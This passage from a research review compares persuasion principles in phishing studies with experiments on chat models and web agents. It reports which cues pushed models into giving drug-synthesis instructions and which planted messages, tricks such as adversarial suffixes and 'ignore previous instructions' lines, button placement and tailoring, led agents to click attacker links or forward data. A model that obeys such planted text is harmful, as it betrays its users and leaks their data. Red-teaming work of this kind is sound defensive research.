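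More recent field experiments have mostly tested whether training helps instead. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, studied the common practice of showing employees training material immediately after they fall for a simulated attack. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees for 12 months and included urgency and authority among its factors, but it mainly examined the long-term effect of mandatory training. A study designed to measure the effect of training doesn't necessarily vary one cue while keeping the rest of the email the same.

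### Clicks on real attacks

Researchers may write simulated phishing emails differently from how criminals write real ones. In *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, van der Heijden and Allodi (2019) instead used about 80,000 real phishing emails that customers had reported to a large European financial organisation in 2018. After removing duplicates and emails without a suspicious link, they had 1,281 emails.

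The researchers labelled 99 of the emails by hand for Cialdini's six original principles and trained a statistical model to find words associated with each principle in the rest. They then looked for the number of visits to the fake website behind each email. The organisation could count a visit whenever a fake site loaded something, such as a logo, from the organisation's own servers. The researchers could match only 40 emails to clicks. These emails had a median of 37 clicks and a maximum of 220.

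Emails received roughly 13% more clicks for each additional principle they used. Emails containing words associated with scarcity or consistency received more clicks, while those containing words associated with reciprocity received fewer. Authority, liking and social proof showed no clear pattern. Clicks fell by about 10% for each extra character by which the sender's fake address differed from the organisation's real name.

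Van der Heijden and Allodi suggest that a bank already has so much authority over its customers that an attacker can't easily add to it. They also suggest that favours arouse suspicion in banking. One email they analysed asked customers to replace their debit cards as part of a free recycling scheme, and they doubt that helping the environment is a good enough reason to renew a card.

This is the only study here that relates Cialdini's principles to the success of real attacks, but its evidence on individual principles is thin. The researchers fitted their main model to only 38 emails. When they included all six principles and resampled the data, the plausible range for scarcity's effect ran from a small decrease in clicks to a small increase. They also did not know how many people had received each email, so an email with 200 clicks may have gone to more people than one with 20. They argue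 that this is unlikely to explain their results, but click counts are still weaker evidence than click rates.

### Judging against clicking

Differences in method are probably not the main reason the studies disagree, because studies that use the same method also disagree. The field experiments by Wright and by Halevi put authority at opposite ends of their rankings, and the judgement tasks by Butavicius and by Lawson nearly do too. Method may still have some effect. People may judge emails more carefully in a laboratory than in their own inboxes, so a cue could look suspicious in a study and still get clicks at work.

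The method does affect how vulnerable people appear, and asking them what they would do can get the comparison between age groups wrong. After their 21 days of emails, participants in the study by Oliveira and colleagues rated how likely they would be to click on a similar set. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people, although older women had been the most likely to click.

Even studies of behaviour do not all measure the same behaviour. Hable (2024) notes in *Contextual Influences on Phishing Susceptibility* that some researchers count a click as falling for the attack, while others also count entering a password on the fake site. A dull payroll notice could attract fewer clicks than a striking offer but collect more passwords, because many people may click on the offer only out of curiosity. A ranking based on clicks would then differ from one based on the harm that companies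 care about.

### How well the message fits the reader

How well a phishing email fits the person reading it has a large effect on whether they fall for it. *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* describes an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 16% of people fell for a phishing email from an unknown sender, compared with 72% when it appeared to come from a friend on a social network. Liking may explain part of the difference, since people comply more with friends, but a message from a friend is also more normal than one from a stranger.

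Other studies also found personalised phishing more effective. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees, and found that employees were more likely to engage with personalised phrasing. In *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), 138 students received generic, tailored and individually targeted scams over several months, and the tailored and targeted ones were more likely to deceive them. The students Butavicius tested judged 34 percentage points more links safe in spear-phishing emails than in generic ones, although the generic emails may also have contained more spelling mistakes and other flaws.

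A cue's effect can also depend on how well it fits the email's subject. Zhuo and colleagues point out that authority makes sense in an email about a password change but less sense in one promoting a product, where it may backfire. This may be why social proof worked best in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, whose emails offered staff heavily discounted restaurant meals. People choose restaurants by asking what others enjoyed, but it is odd for a chief officer to call a dinner offer a priority for the organisation. Fit may also explain why authority added so little to the account warning in the survey by Raywood-Burke and colleagues, since such a warning presumably sounds official already.

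The fit between cue and setting could also reconcile the two judgement studies. Butavicius and colleagues found that authority helped students detect generic phishing but left them unable to detect spear-phishing. If Lawson's emails were mostly generic, we would therefore expect them to arouse suspicion, as they did. But Butavicius's team used only one email for each combination of cue and type, so the wording of individual emails could have produced the same pattern. A researcher would need several emails for each cue in each setting to separate the effects of fit and wording.

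### How researchers code the principles

Two researchers can also assign the same email to different principles. One of the authority emails in the study by Oliveira and colleagues claims to come from a county prison service. It says that the reader is the emergency contact for someone in custody and has two days to get in touch. The official sender is an authority cue, but many other researchers would code the two-day deadline as scarcity. Some people may also click only to find out who has been arrested. If the email gets many clicks, it is hard to know which feature caused them.

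Threats are also hard to assign to a single principle. Van der Heijden and Allodi illustrate scarcity with a warning that access to an account will be restricted unless the reader updates it within 48 hours. But they define authority partly by the possibility of punishment for not complying, and restricting an account is a punishment. De Bona and Paci could reasonably have called the same warning urgency. The warning also threatens a loss, and most of the evidence that Zhuo and colleagues review suggests that threatened losses persuade people more than promised rewards do, whichever principle the researcher has in mind.

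Labels assigned by a computer can differ more from Cialdini's meanings than labels assigned by people. The words that Van der Heijden and Allodi's model associated with scarcity included "charge", "direct" and "debit", and those for social proof included "all" and "customer". Banks use all of these words in ordinary letters. The model may have identified emails about payments rather than emails that made something seem scarce.

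Broad definitions can make a principle appear almost anywhere. Khadka treated words such as "update" and "information" as signs of reciprocity because they imply that the sender is offering something, which helps explain why reciprocity was more common than authority in that count. Khadka also included, under liking and similarity, a notice that the reader's credit-card security details had recently changed. Few people would recognise these examples as the favours or friendliness that Cialdini described.

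Coding an attack after it has succeeded leaves even more room for interpretation. *Business Email Compromise (BEC) and Cyberpsychology* (Ecclesie Agazzi, 2020) examined two frauds in which criminals impersonated company executives, and found all six principles in both. In the larger fraud, an employee of the technology company Ubiquiti made 14 transfers worth $46.7 million in 17 days. The paper counted the requirement that he work with an outside lawyer as social proof, and his wish to reward the company for involving him in an important task as reciprocity. Definitions this flexible would fit any successful fraud, so the two cases are no evidence that the principles could have predicted either one.

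Some of the conflicting results on scarcity could be due to differences in coding, because researchers disagree about whether scarcity includes deadlines and threats. Coding explains the conflicting results on authority less well, because researchers broadly agree that an email from a senior executive uses authority.

### Is there a stable human ranking?

Placing the results side by side shows how little they agree:

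| Study | Method and size | Strongest cue | Weakest cue, or cue that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Simulated phishing, more than 2,600 people | Techniques that offer a feeling of choice | Authority |
| Halevi and colleagues | Simulated phishing | Authority | Not compared here |
| Butavicius and colleagues | Judging 12 emails, 121 students | Authority, but not clearly better than no cue | Social proof |
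| Oliveira and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | Simulated phishing, 158 people | Scarcity for the young, reciprocity for the old; authority worked on both | Varied with age |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated phishing, nine emails to 62,000 employees | Authority increased clicks | Not ranked |
| Taib and colleagues | Simulated phishing, more than 56,000 employees | Social proof | Not compared here |
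| Van der Heijden and Allodi | Clicks on 38 real phishing emails | Scarcity and consistency | Reciprocity |
| De Bona and Paci | Simulated phishing, 191 employees | Urgency | Authority (the only other cue) |
| Lawson and colleagues | Judging emails | Liking | Authority and scarcity |
| Raywood-Burke and colleagues | Saying how they would respond, 271 adults | Authority or urgency, depending on the subject | Varied with the subject |

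Authority ranks first more often than any other cue, but researchers also test it more often. Several of these studies left out reciprocity, commitment and liking. Butavicius and colleagues did so because they thought those principles depend on a continuing relationship, which doesn't exist when a stranger sends an email. None of the studies' rankings include unity. Zhuo and colleagues found that phishing studies almost never report effect sizes, which would make the results difficult to pool statistically.

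Phishing studies have found no stable ranking of how well the principles work on people. The evidence supports a narrower prediction, that a cue will work better when it fits the kind of message the reader expects. A language model's results therefore can't be compared with a general human ranking. They might agree with Butavicius's results and contradict Wright's, so a meaningful comparison would have to give people and models the same messages.

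## Experiments on chat models with matched control prompts

A researcher can test a persuasion cue on a language model by opening a thousand fresh conversations and changing only the cue. Comparing two versions of a phishing email on humans requires either different people for each version or the same people after they have seen the first one. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests, so researchers can measure a cue's effect by counting how often the model complies. In these experiments the user directly asks for something the model usually refuses, so they test persuasion without prompt injection. The model has no tools, so the worst result is a harmful answer.

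### The 2025 study of GPT-4o mini

In their preliminary study, Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic. For each principle, they wrote one prompt with a cue and a matched control prompt. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request, principle and version, 28,000 in all. They also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each answer complied, after checking a sample of its judgments by hand. The model complied in 33.3% of conversations with control prompts and 72.0% of those with cues.

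| Principle | Cue (and what the control had instead) | Insult: control → cue (lift) | Drug: control → cue (lift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer vouches for the request (a man who knows nothing about AI) | 31.9% → 72.4% (+40.5) | 4.7% → 95.2% (+90.5) |
| Commitment | The model has just granted a milder request (no earlier request) | 18.8% → 100.0% (+81.2) | 0.7% → 100.0% (+99.3) |
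| Liking | Praise for the model (praise for human beings) | 28.3% → 49.6% (+21.3) | 99.9% → 99.6% (−0.3) |
| Reciprocity | The user spent a lot of time helping the model (a little time) | 12.2% → 22.5% (+10.3) | 85.4% → 92.3% (+6.9) |
| Scarcity | The model has one minute to help (unlimited time) | 13.2% → 85.1% (+71.9) | 47.9% → 77.0% (+29.1) |
| Social proof | Most other models complied (few did) | 90.4% → 95.8% (+5.4) | 1.0% → 17.5% (+16.5) |
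| Unity | The user feels the model is family (no such claim) | 2.1% → 46.5% (+44.4) | 29.6% → 54.2% (+24.6) |

Commitment increased compliance the most for both requests, but the order of the other principles depended on the request. Scarcity came second for the insult request, and authority came second for the drug request.

When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, bringing the total to 70,000 conversations, the average lift fell to 28.4 points. They also tried the prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model. In 12 of the 49 combinations of principle and request, GPT-4o complied every time with the control prompt, so the cues could not raise compliance. In another 10, it never complied with either version. In the other 27, the cues raised compliance from 23% to 33%, a much smaller increase than in the smaller model.

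### The 2026 study of three reasoning models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues ran a stricter version in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (PNAS, May 2026). They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three can write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers wanted to know whether this would protect them from persuasion.

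This time every request was for instructions for making a controlled substance. The researchers took candidates from US government lists, grouped them by type and ran a pilot on each one. They then drew one substance from each of six groups, such as opioids and stimulants, using only those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This avoided the ceiling and floor effects that spoiled much of the GPT-4o test. The results therefore describe borderline requests, and the same cues may have no effect on requests that models reliably refuse.

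Newer models often hedge, so the researchers scored answers on three levels instead of two. A refusal counted as no compliance, an answer that named ingredients but withheld details such as quantities and temperatures as partial compliance, and a substantive procedure with such details as full compliance. A language model scored the answers. Two people independently rated a random sample of 70 conversations to check its scores, and the human and machine scores correlated at about 0.73. That is adequate for averages over thousands of conversations, as long as the scoring model applies the same standard to both versions of a prompt. A sample of 70 is too small to check this for each principle.

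Each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version had 500 conversations, making 126,000 in all:

| Principle | Cue (and what the control had instead) | Control | With cue | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks (a stranger) | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has just answered an easier, related question (no earlier question) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
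| Liking | Praise for the model's explanations (a mention of them) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user has copied out notes for the model by hand (photographed them) | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | System data show a restart approaching (no such data) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | Students commonly look for ways to do this (courses commonly discuss it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | The model's sister asks (a stranger) | 23% | 45% | 22 |

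Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that these rates count compliance "in some capacity", so some of the extra answers may have been too incomplete to use. Compliance rose for all 21 model-principle pairs, and the increase was statistically significant for 19. This is good evidence for the weakest meaning of "predict", that cues which raise compliance in people can also raise it in models.

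The averages combine widely different results. Unity raised compliance by 22 points overall, but Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reports that it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with the steroid request from 6% to 66%. Jordan (2026) reports in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that commitment raised GPT-5 mini's compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%.

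### How much depended on the control prompts

All seven control prompts for the drug in the 2025 study asked for the same thing, but compliance ranged from 0.7% for the bare request to 99.9% for the liking control, in which the user praised humanity, asked for a favour and mentioned having a chemistry question. The researchers meant neither prompt to persuade, yet the difference between them was as large as the increase from the strongest cue. Because compliance with the liking control was already near 100%, the liking cue could hardly raise it further.

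In the 2026 results, the control for commitment was again the bare question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the liking, reciprocity, authority or unity cues. The authority and unity prompts put the question inside a short story in which the model plays a chemistry student, and the story may have made the models more cautious. If so, mentioning the famous scientist or the sister only restored some of the compliance lost by adding the story. The cues did raise compliance over their matched controls, but an attacker would have gained nothing by using these prompts instead of the bare question.

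Some controls also contain a version of the principle under test. The treatment and control prompts for reciprocity both include a favour, so the lift of 7 points is the effect of a more laborious favour over an easier one. Falk's charity experiment would likewise have missed the effect of giving anything at all if it had compared four postcards only with one. By contrast, the 2025 control for social proof told the model that most others had refused, which could have lowered compliance and made the cue look stronger than it would against a neutral prompt.

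The number of conversations doesn't solve these problems. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error on the 2026 lift for authority is only about 1.3 points, but that applies to one pair of prompts. We can't infer from it what effect another famous name, or the same name in an email signature, would have had. Meincke and colleagues note that effects varied substantially with the wording of each principle, and they repeat their earlier warning against ranking the principles.

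### Cues that barely fit their principles

Both scarcity conditions used time pressure, and neither made anything scarce. In 2025 the user gave the model a minute to help. In 2026 the request came with technical data that included a countdown to a restart. Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that they had to hide the countdown in a long list of dull information so that newer models would not suspect the time pressure was artificial. The 9-point lift therefore shows that a disguised deadline can work. It is not evidence that the open deadlines in phishing emails would work, and it has little to do with Worchel's cookie experiment.

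The 2026 authority cue is also very different from Milgram's experimenter or Hofling's doctor. The famous scientist is long dead, appears as a character in a scene, and gives no order. A model that complies may be continuing a story in which a famous chemist gets an answer, without treating the user as an authority.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if a survey of people recommends it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. One might expect the opposite, because people conform more to others like themselves. The 2025 social proof cue, however, described what other language models had done, and it raised compliance by 5.4 and 16.5 points. Perhaps GPT-4o mini differed from the newer models, or perhaps the control lowered compliance by saying that most models had refused.

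Commitment has the largest lift in both studies and is also the hardest to interpret. Freedman and Fraser's explanation was that people who grant a small request may come to see themselves as helpful. A model that has granted one may just be continuing a pattern, because its prompt now contains a question about making something, followed by full instructions. Models readily imitate examples in their prompts, including their own earlier answers.

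Jordan's experiment provides some evidence on this. Jordan asked nine models for opinions that they often refused to give, and in one condition each model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. This lowered compliance with the later request on all nine. On GPT-5 mini, compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%, although the commitment cue had doubled it in the same version of the model. Having helped once is evidently not enough to raise compliance. The earlier answer may need to resemble the forbidden one, as it would if the model were imitating it. But in Freedman and Fraser's experiment, even signing an unrelated petition made people more willing to accept the billboard. The evidence is indirect, because the requests in the two studies were very different. A better test would show a model the same compliant answer in two conditions, presented as its own in one and as another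 assistant's in the other. The difference in attribution should affect compliance only if the model is influenced by commitment.

### When models notice the persuasion

During the 2026 tests, the models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning. "The user is trying to butter me up," one wrote in the liking condition. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models resist a tactic when they detect it and comply far less, though they gave no figures. Friestad and Wright described a similar response in consumers.

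But the resemblance could mislead, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what caused its answer. A model that was going to refuse anyway might mention the flattery as a justification. Researchers could test this by telling the model in advance that users may flatter it and checking whether lift falls. Liking still had a positive lift on average, so either the models usually missed the flattery or noticing it didn't always stop them from complying.

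### Persuasive rewording

Earlier work on persuading chat models rarely used matched controls. The best-known example is a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues, who had harmful requests rewritten in persuasive language. According to *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Zeng's team identified forty techniques in thirteen strategies, a much broader set than Cialdini's seven principles. The team released its prompts soon after publication, once it had confirmed that the prompts no longer worked on updated models, according to *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026).

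Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied this approach to Cialdini's principles. They used a language model without safety training to rewrite each of 520 harmful requests in seven ways, one for each principle, and tested the rewrites on six open models. Success rates rose on every model, for example from 20.0% to 45.8% on Llama 3 and from 0.8% to 29.4% on Phi-4.

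But the persuasive attack counted as a success if any of the seven versions worked, while the plain request had one attempt. Seven independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 79% of the time, so repeated attempts alone could explain the result on Llama 3. On Phi-4, seven attempts at the plain rate would reach only about 5%, so the rewriting must have helped, though Cialdini's principles may not be the reason. A rewriting that used only logical argument, which is not one of his principles, did better than all seven combined on four of the six models. Any fluent rewording might make a crude request harder to recognise.

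The researchers also scored each principle separately by how much harmful information its version of each request obtained. This comparison is fairer because each principle had one version of each request. Authority ranked first on two models and last on another, while reciprocity ranked last on five of the six models.

### Asking for too much first

Jordan's main experiment tested the door-in-the-face technique. Each of the 60 modest requests asked for one critical opinion about a type of real institution. The excessive version asked the model to rank every such institution, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan ran each item ten times per condition and counted an answer as compliant only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was.

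| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request | Change from asking directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
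| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The technique raised compliance on four models and lowered it on three, and the changes on GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. With the harmless question as the control, the technique would have appeared to raise compliance on all nine. Like the technique, that control includes an earlier exchange, which is an advantage, but Jordan compares the technique with a direct request because a real user can always ask directly.

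In another condition, the models first refused a large request on an unrelated topic. Every model complied more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Retreating from a larger version therefore seems to raise compliance on every model, as the human theory of concessions would predict. The effect of having just refused something differed between models. An unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 on Haiku 4.5. Where door-in-the-face lowered compliance, the models don't seem to have been reacting to a persuasion tactic they had detected, since none of the 5,400 replies in that condition mentioned one, although a model could react to a tactic without saying so.

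The gains disappeared when Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public safety tests. No model improved significantly, and Opus 5, which had gained most from the technique, did 13.3 points worse than when asked directly. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, rather than an opinion. When Jordan had 265 of them rewritten as requests to explain the same topic, the models answered 263 of them every time. Changing what the user asked for had a much larger effect than any change in how the user asked. This makes refusals in chat a less promising way to predict unsafe actions by agents, because an email that an agent sends is closer to usable content than to an opinion.

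### Persuasion without a forbidden request

Safety training complicates all these experiments, because a cue may work by making a request look less harmful rather than by persuading. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models two harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to argue that remote work raises productivity and that it lowers it. They put a short persuasive phrase before the second instruction and recorded which one the model followed. Without the phrase, models usually tried to follow both. As a control, they inserted nonsense text of similar length.

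They wrote 400 phrases, about 30 for each of 13 strategies, so their results depend much less on the wording of any one phrase than those of Meincke and colleagues do. On five open models, the phrases made the model follow only the second instruction 1.4 to 3.3 times as often as nonsense did. The strategies ranked in much the same order on all five models, with reciprocity, claims of official status and blunt commands near the top and social proof near the bottom. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found almost the reverse for reciprocity and social proof.

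Wording may still explain part of this order. The example of reciprocity reminds the model how patient the user has been and then tells it to help now, whereas the example of social proof ends by asking whether it can help. If the other phrases follow the same pattern, some of reciprocity's advantage may come from firmer demands. Individual phrases within a strategy also varied widely in effectiveness. Models followed the second instruction 74% to 85% of the time with the ten best phrases and less than 11% of the time with the ten worst.

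### Threats, tips and emotional appeals

Some users believe that threatening a model or offering it money improves its answers. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether such appeals raise accuracy on difficult science and engineering questions. They gave five models eight kinds of appeal, including threats of violence, tips of up to a trillion dollars and a story about a mother with cancer, and asked each question 25 times. Overall accuracy barely changed, although the cancer story raised one model's engineering score by nearly ten points. On single questions, an appeal could raise accuracy by 36 points or lower it by 35, with no way to tell in advance which would happen.

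Emotional language has similarly small effects. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put short expressions of feelings such as fear, anger and happiness before questions from six standard tests. No emotion changed accuracy on school arithmetic by as much as two points, while rewording the problem lowered it by up to nearly eight. Effects were larger and less consistent on questions about social situations. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), the largest change in accuracy was about 2%, which came from encouragement.

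The evidence on politeness is mixed. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* describes an experiment in which rudeness improved GPT-4o's answers, though the researchers thought tone might not affect more advanced models.

These results are consistent with the experiments on refusals. Offering a tip won't enable a model to solve a physics problem beyond its ability, but a model that can explain how to make a drug may either do so or refuse. Pressure has more scope to change whether a model complies with a request than whether it is able to, and unsafe actions by agents mostly depend on compliance.

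One of the threats did have a clear effect on accuracy. It was an email between two colleagues warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, with the exam question underneath. Two Gemini models scored much worse with this prompt because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

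## Experiments with persuasive text planted in what agents read

An attacker who plants text has to divert the agent from its user's task to another one, which is a different problem from getting a chat model to drop a refusal. Researchers can count the agent's actions, such as clicks, emails sent and payments. But few have included a matched control, so we know more about how often agents act on planted text than about whether the persuasion in it makes a difference.

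### How TRAP works

TRAP, a benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, is the main test of all seven principles on agents. It uses working copies of six websites (Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, Amazon, DoorDash and Upwork), with three ordinary tasks for each, such as finding a new deadline in an email or collecting complaints about cold pizza from restaurant reviews. The researchers replaced some text that outsiders can edit on the real site, such as a review or a profile, with a message telling the agent to click a button or link.

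Each message combined one of Cialdini's principles with one of five methods aimed at language models:

- a string of odd characters after the instruction, called an adversarial suffix
- invented reasoning steps for the agent to adopt as its own plan
- examples of earlier clicks, which set a pattern for the model to continue
- a role or story in which clicking is the helpful thing to do
- an order to ignore previous instructions

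Combining the seven principles with the five methods gives 35 messages, and pairing each message with each of the 18 tasks gives 630 combinations. The team ran every combination once on each of six models, for 3,780 runs. An attack counted as successful as soon as the agent clicked, which took it to a pornographic site that stood in for one the attacker controlled.

Agents clicked in 948 runs, or 25%:

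| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | GPT-5's successful attacks that also worked on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% | 73.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% | 88.8% |

A low attack success rate can reflect incompetence rather than good judgement. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the tasks even without an attack, so some attacks on it may have failed for this reason. In 639 runs, agents met the planted text and then used all 35 allowed steps, which suggests that they were stuck in a loop.

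The last column matters to an attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that work on the most resistant model usually work on weaker ones too, while attacks on weaker models transfer poorly. In their tests, 90% of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also worked on Claude, but only 56.2% of those that succeeded against Claude worked on GPT-5.

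Much of that asymmetry arises because more combinations worked on Claude (128) than on GPT-5 (80). The 72 that worked on both are therefore 56% of Claude's total but 90% of GPT-5's. This overlap is much larger than the roughly 16 expected by chance. However, the two models may both be vulnerable on certain tasks or to buttons, rather than to certain kinds of persuasion. Of the 80 combinations that worked on GPT-5, 77 involved a button.

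### Clicks by principle

Korgul and colleagues report how many of the 948 successes used each principle. Since each principle appeared in 540 runs, we can turn these counts into success rates:

| Principle | What the example message claims | Clicks in 540 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Other users took this step and finished the task | 172 | 31.9% |
| Commitment | The agent has always taken this step before | 170 | 31.5% |
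| Reciprocity | The sender will return the favour | 134 | 24.8% |
| Authority | An administrator's policy requires this step | 130 | 24.1% |
| Scarcity | Access to the information will soon expire | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking | The sender appreciates the agent and has made it a shortcut | 113 | 20.9% |
| Unity | The sender and the agent are on the same team | 99 | 18.3% |

Social proof got about 1.7 times as many clicks as unity, a gap of 13.5 points. By the formula given earlier, the margin of error on that gap is about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance. However, the formula treats the runs as independent, and these runs reuse the same 18 tasks. The results for reciprocity, authority and scarcity are too close to rank.

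The order of the principles also differed by model. GPT-5 clicked most often in response to social proof and commitment, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in response to authority, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in response to reciprocity.

Some of the messages only loosely match their principles. The reciprocity message promises a later favour, whereas Regan's students had already received their Coke. The commitment message refers to past clicks that never happened, but the householders in Freedman and Fraser's study had actually agreed to an earlier request. The social proof message says that other users finished the task by clicking, which is also evidence that clicking works. An agent could therefore click because it is trying to finish its task, without any tendency to follow a crowd.

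### Buttons, placement and tailoring

Other features of the attack made more difference than the choice of principle:

| What changed | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle (unity → social proof) | 18.3% | 31.9% | 1.7 |
| Method aimed at the model (ignore instructions → odd characters) | 14.6% | 30.7% | 2.1 |
| Tailoring to a food-delivery task (no → yes) | 6.7% | 16.7% | 2.5 |
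| Tailoring to a calendar task (no → yes) | 3.3% | 18.6% | 5.6 |
| Form, in a paired test on one email task (link → button) | 7% | 53% | 7.5 |

In the full benchmark, 735 of the 948 successful attacks came from buttons and 213 from links. But each task came with only one of the two, and the tasks with buttons may have been easier to attack. Korgul and colleagues therefore ran a paired test on one email task, using the same 35 messages with a button and then with a link. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links.

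To tailor a message, the team changed at most a fifth of its words so that it mentioned the task. For example, a message would say that the agent had to click to see the details of the meeting, rather than "the content". They tried this on only two tasks, and untailored messages rarely worked on either, so the ratios in the table may not hold elsewhere. On the food-delivery task, DeepSeek-R1 clicked slightly less often with tailored messages.

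Placement mattered too. On the LinkedIn copy, three open models acted on planted text in a candidate's "About" section in about half the attempts, but almost never on planted text in a random post. The tasks were about the candidate, so the agents had a reason to read that section closely.

The models' written reasoning suggests why form and fit matter. DeepSeek-R1 thought a planted button would reveal the rest of an email. Claude Sonnet 3.7 thought an administrator's notice was blocking the restaurant reviews, and clicked to accept the terms. Both agents treated the click as a step in the user's task. A button looks more like such a step than a link does, and a message about the meeting looks more like one than a message about "content" does.

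*The Long Con on the Web* (2026) describes fraudulent pages aimed at coding agents. The pages first make the attacker's request look like a natural part of the work, then add pressure through official-looking rules, threatened losses and deadlines that the agent can't check. One page presents the request as a quicker route to the result the agent is already seeking, which is not one of Cialdini's principles.

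The written reasoning is weaker evidence about particular principles. On a related task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized that a message offering a friendly shortcut was manipulative, and Korgul and colleagues suggest that its training prepared it better for friendly manipulation than for official language. But commitment and reciprocity worked most often on Claude across the whole benchmark, so a few chosen examples may give the wrong impression.

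### What the missing control prevents

Every TRAP message uses one of the seven principles, and none simply asks the agent to click, so the results can't show how much any principle changed the click rate. The published figures are consistent with very different effects. If a plain request with the same button would have got clicks in 24% of runs, authority and scarcity added nothing, and liking and unity reduced clicks. If it would have got clicks in only 5%, all seven principles increased them.

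The results can still show that some messages worked better than others, but not that a cue that raises compliance in people also raises it in agents. That relationship is the weakest of the three meanings of "predict".

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) illustrates why a plain request of the same length would be a better control than no planted text. Before starting a task, agents saw persuasive text unrelated to it, neutral text of similar length, or neither. Compared with agents that saw neither, those that saw persuasive text worked about 13 seconds longer, and those that saw neutral text finished about 22 seconds sooner. The apparent effect of persuasion is about 13 or 34 seconds, depending on the control. The experiment measured how agents worked, not whether they acted unsafely, but extra text could distort a count of unsafe actions in the same way.

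### Tests that include neutral wording

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) compared persuasive wording with a plain request. GPT-4o mini acted as an office agent in 20 situations involving calendars, email, files, permissions and deletions. The first tool's output contained an extra instruction, such as one to send the data to an outside address. Rashidi counted an attack as successful only when the attacker's address or other target appeared in an action the agent tried to take, which is closer to real harm than a click.

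| Wording | Successes in 20 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: also send the data to this address | 5 | 25% |
| Helpful: sending it will make the answer complete | 11 | 55% |
| Authority: an official or urgent notice requires it | 12 | 60% |
| Persona: the agent is now in a mode that forwards data | 15 | 75% |

Authority had a lift of 35 points, but 20 trials are too few to be confident in that result. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 5.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Rashidi calculates that a study would need about 28 trials per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

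Rashidi compared the other three wordings only with authority, and found no significant differences. Comparing persona directly with neutral by the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004, which is good evidence that wording matters. But it isn't evidence for Cialdini's principles, because none of them involves telling an agent that it has switched modes.

The authority messages also combined several cues, a problem that more trials would not solve. Some announced a system update, some cited compliance rules and some claimed to override the agent's instructions, often in urgent language. The neutral message was a single plain sentence. The 35-point difference may therefore come from the urgency, the override claim or the extra text.

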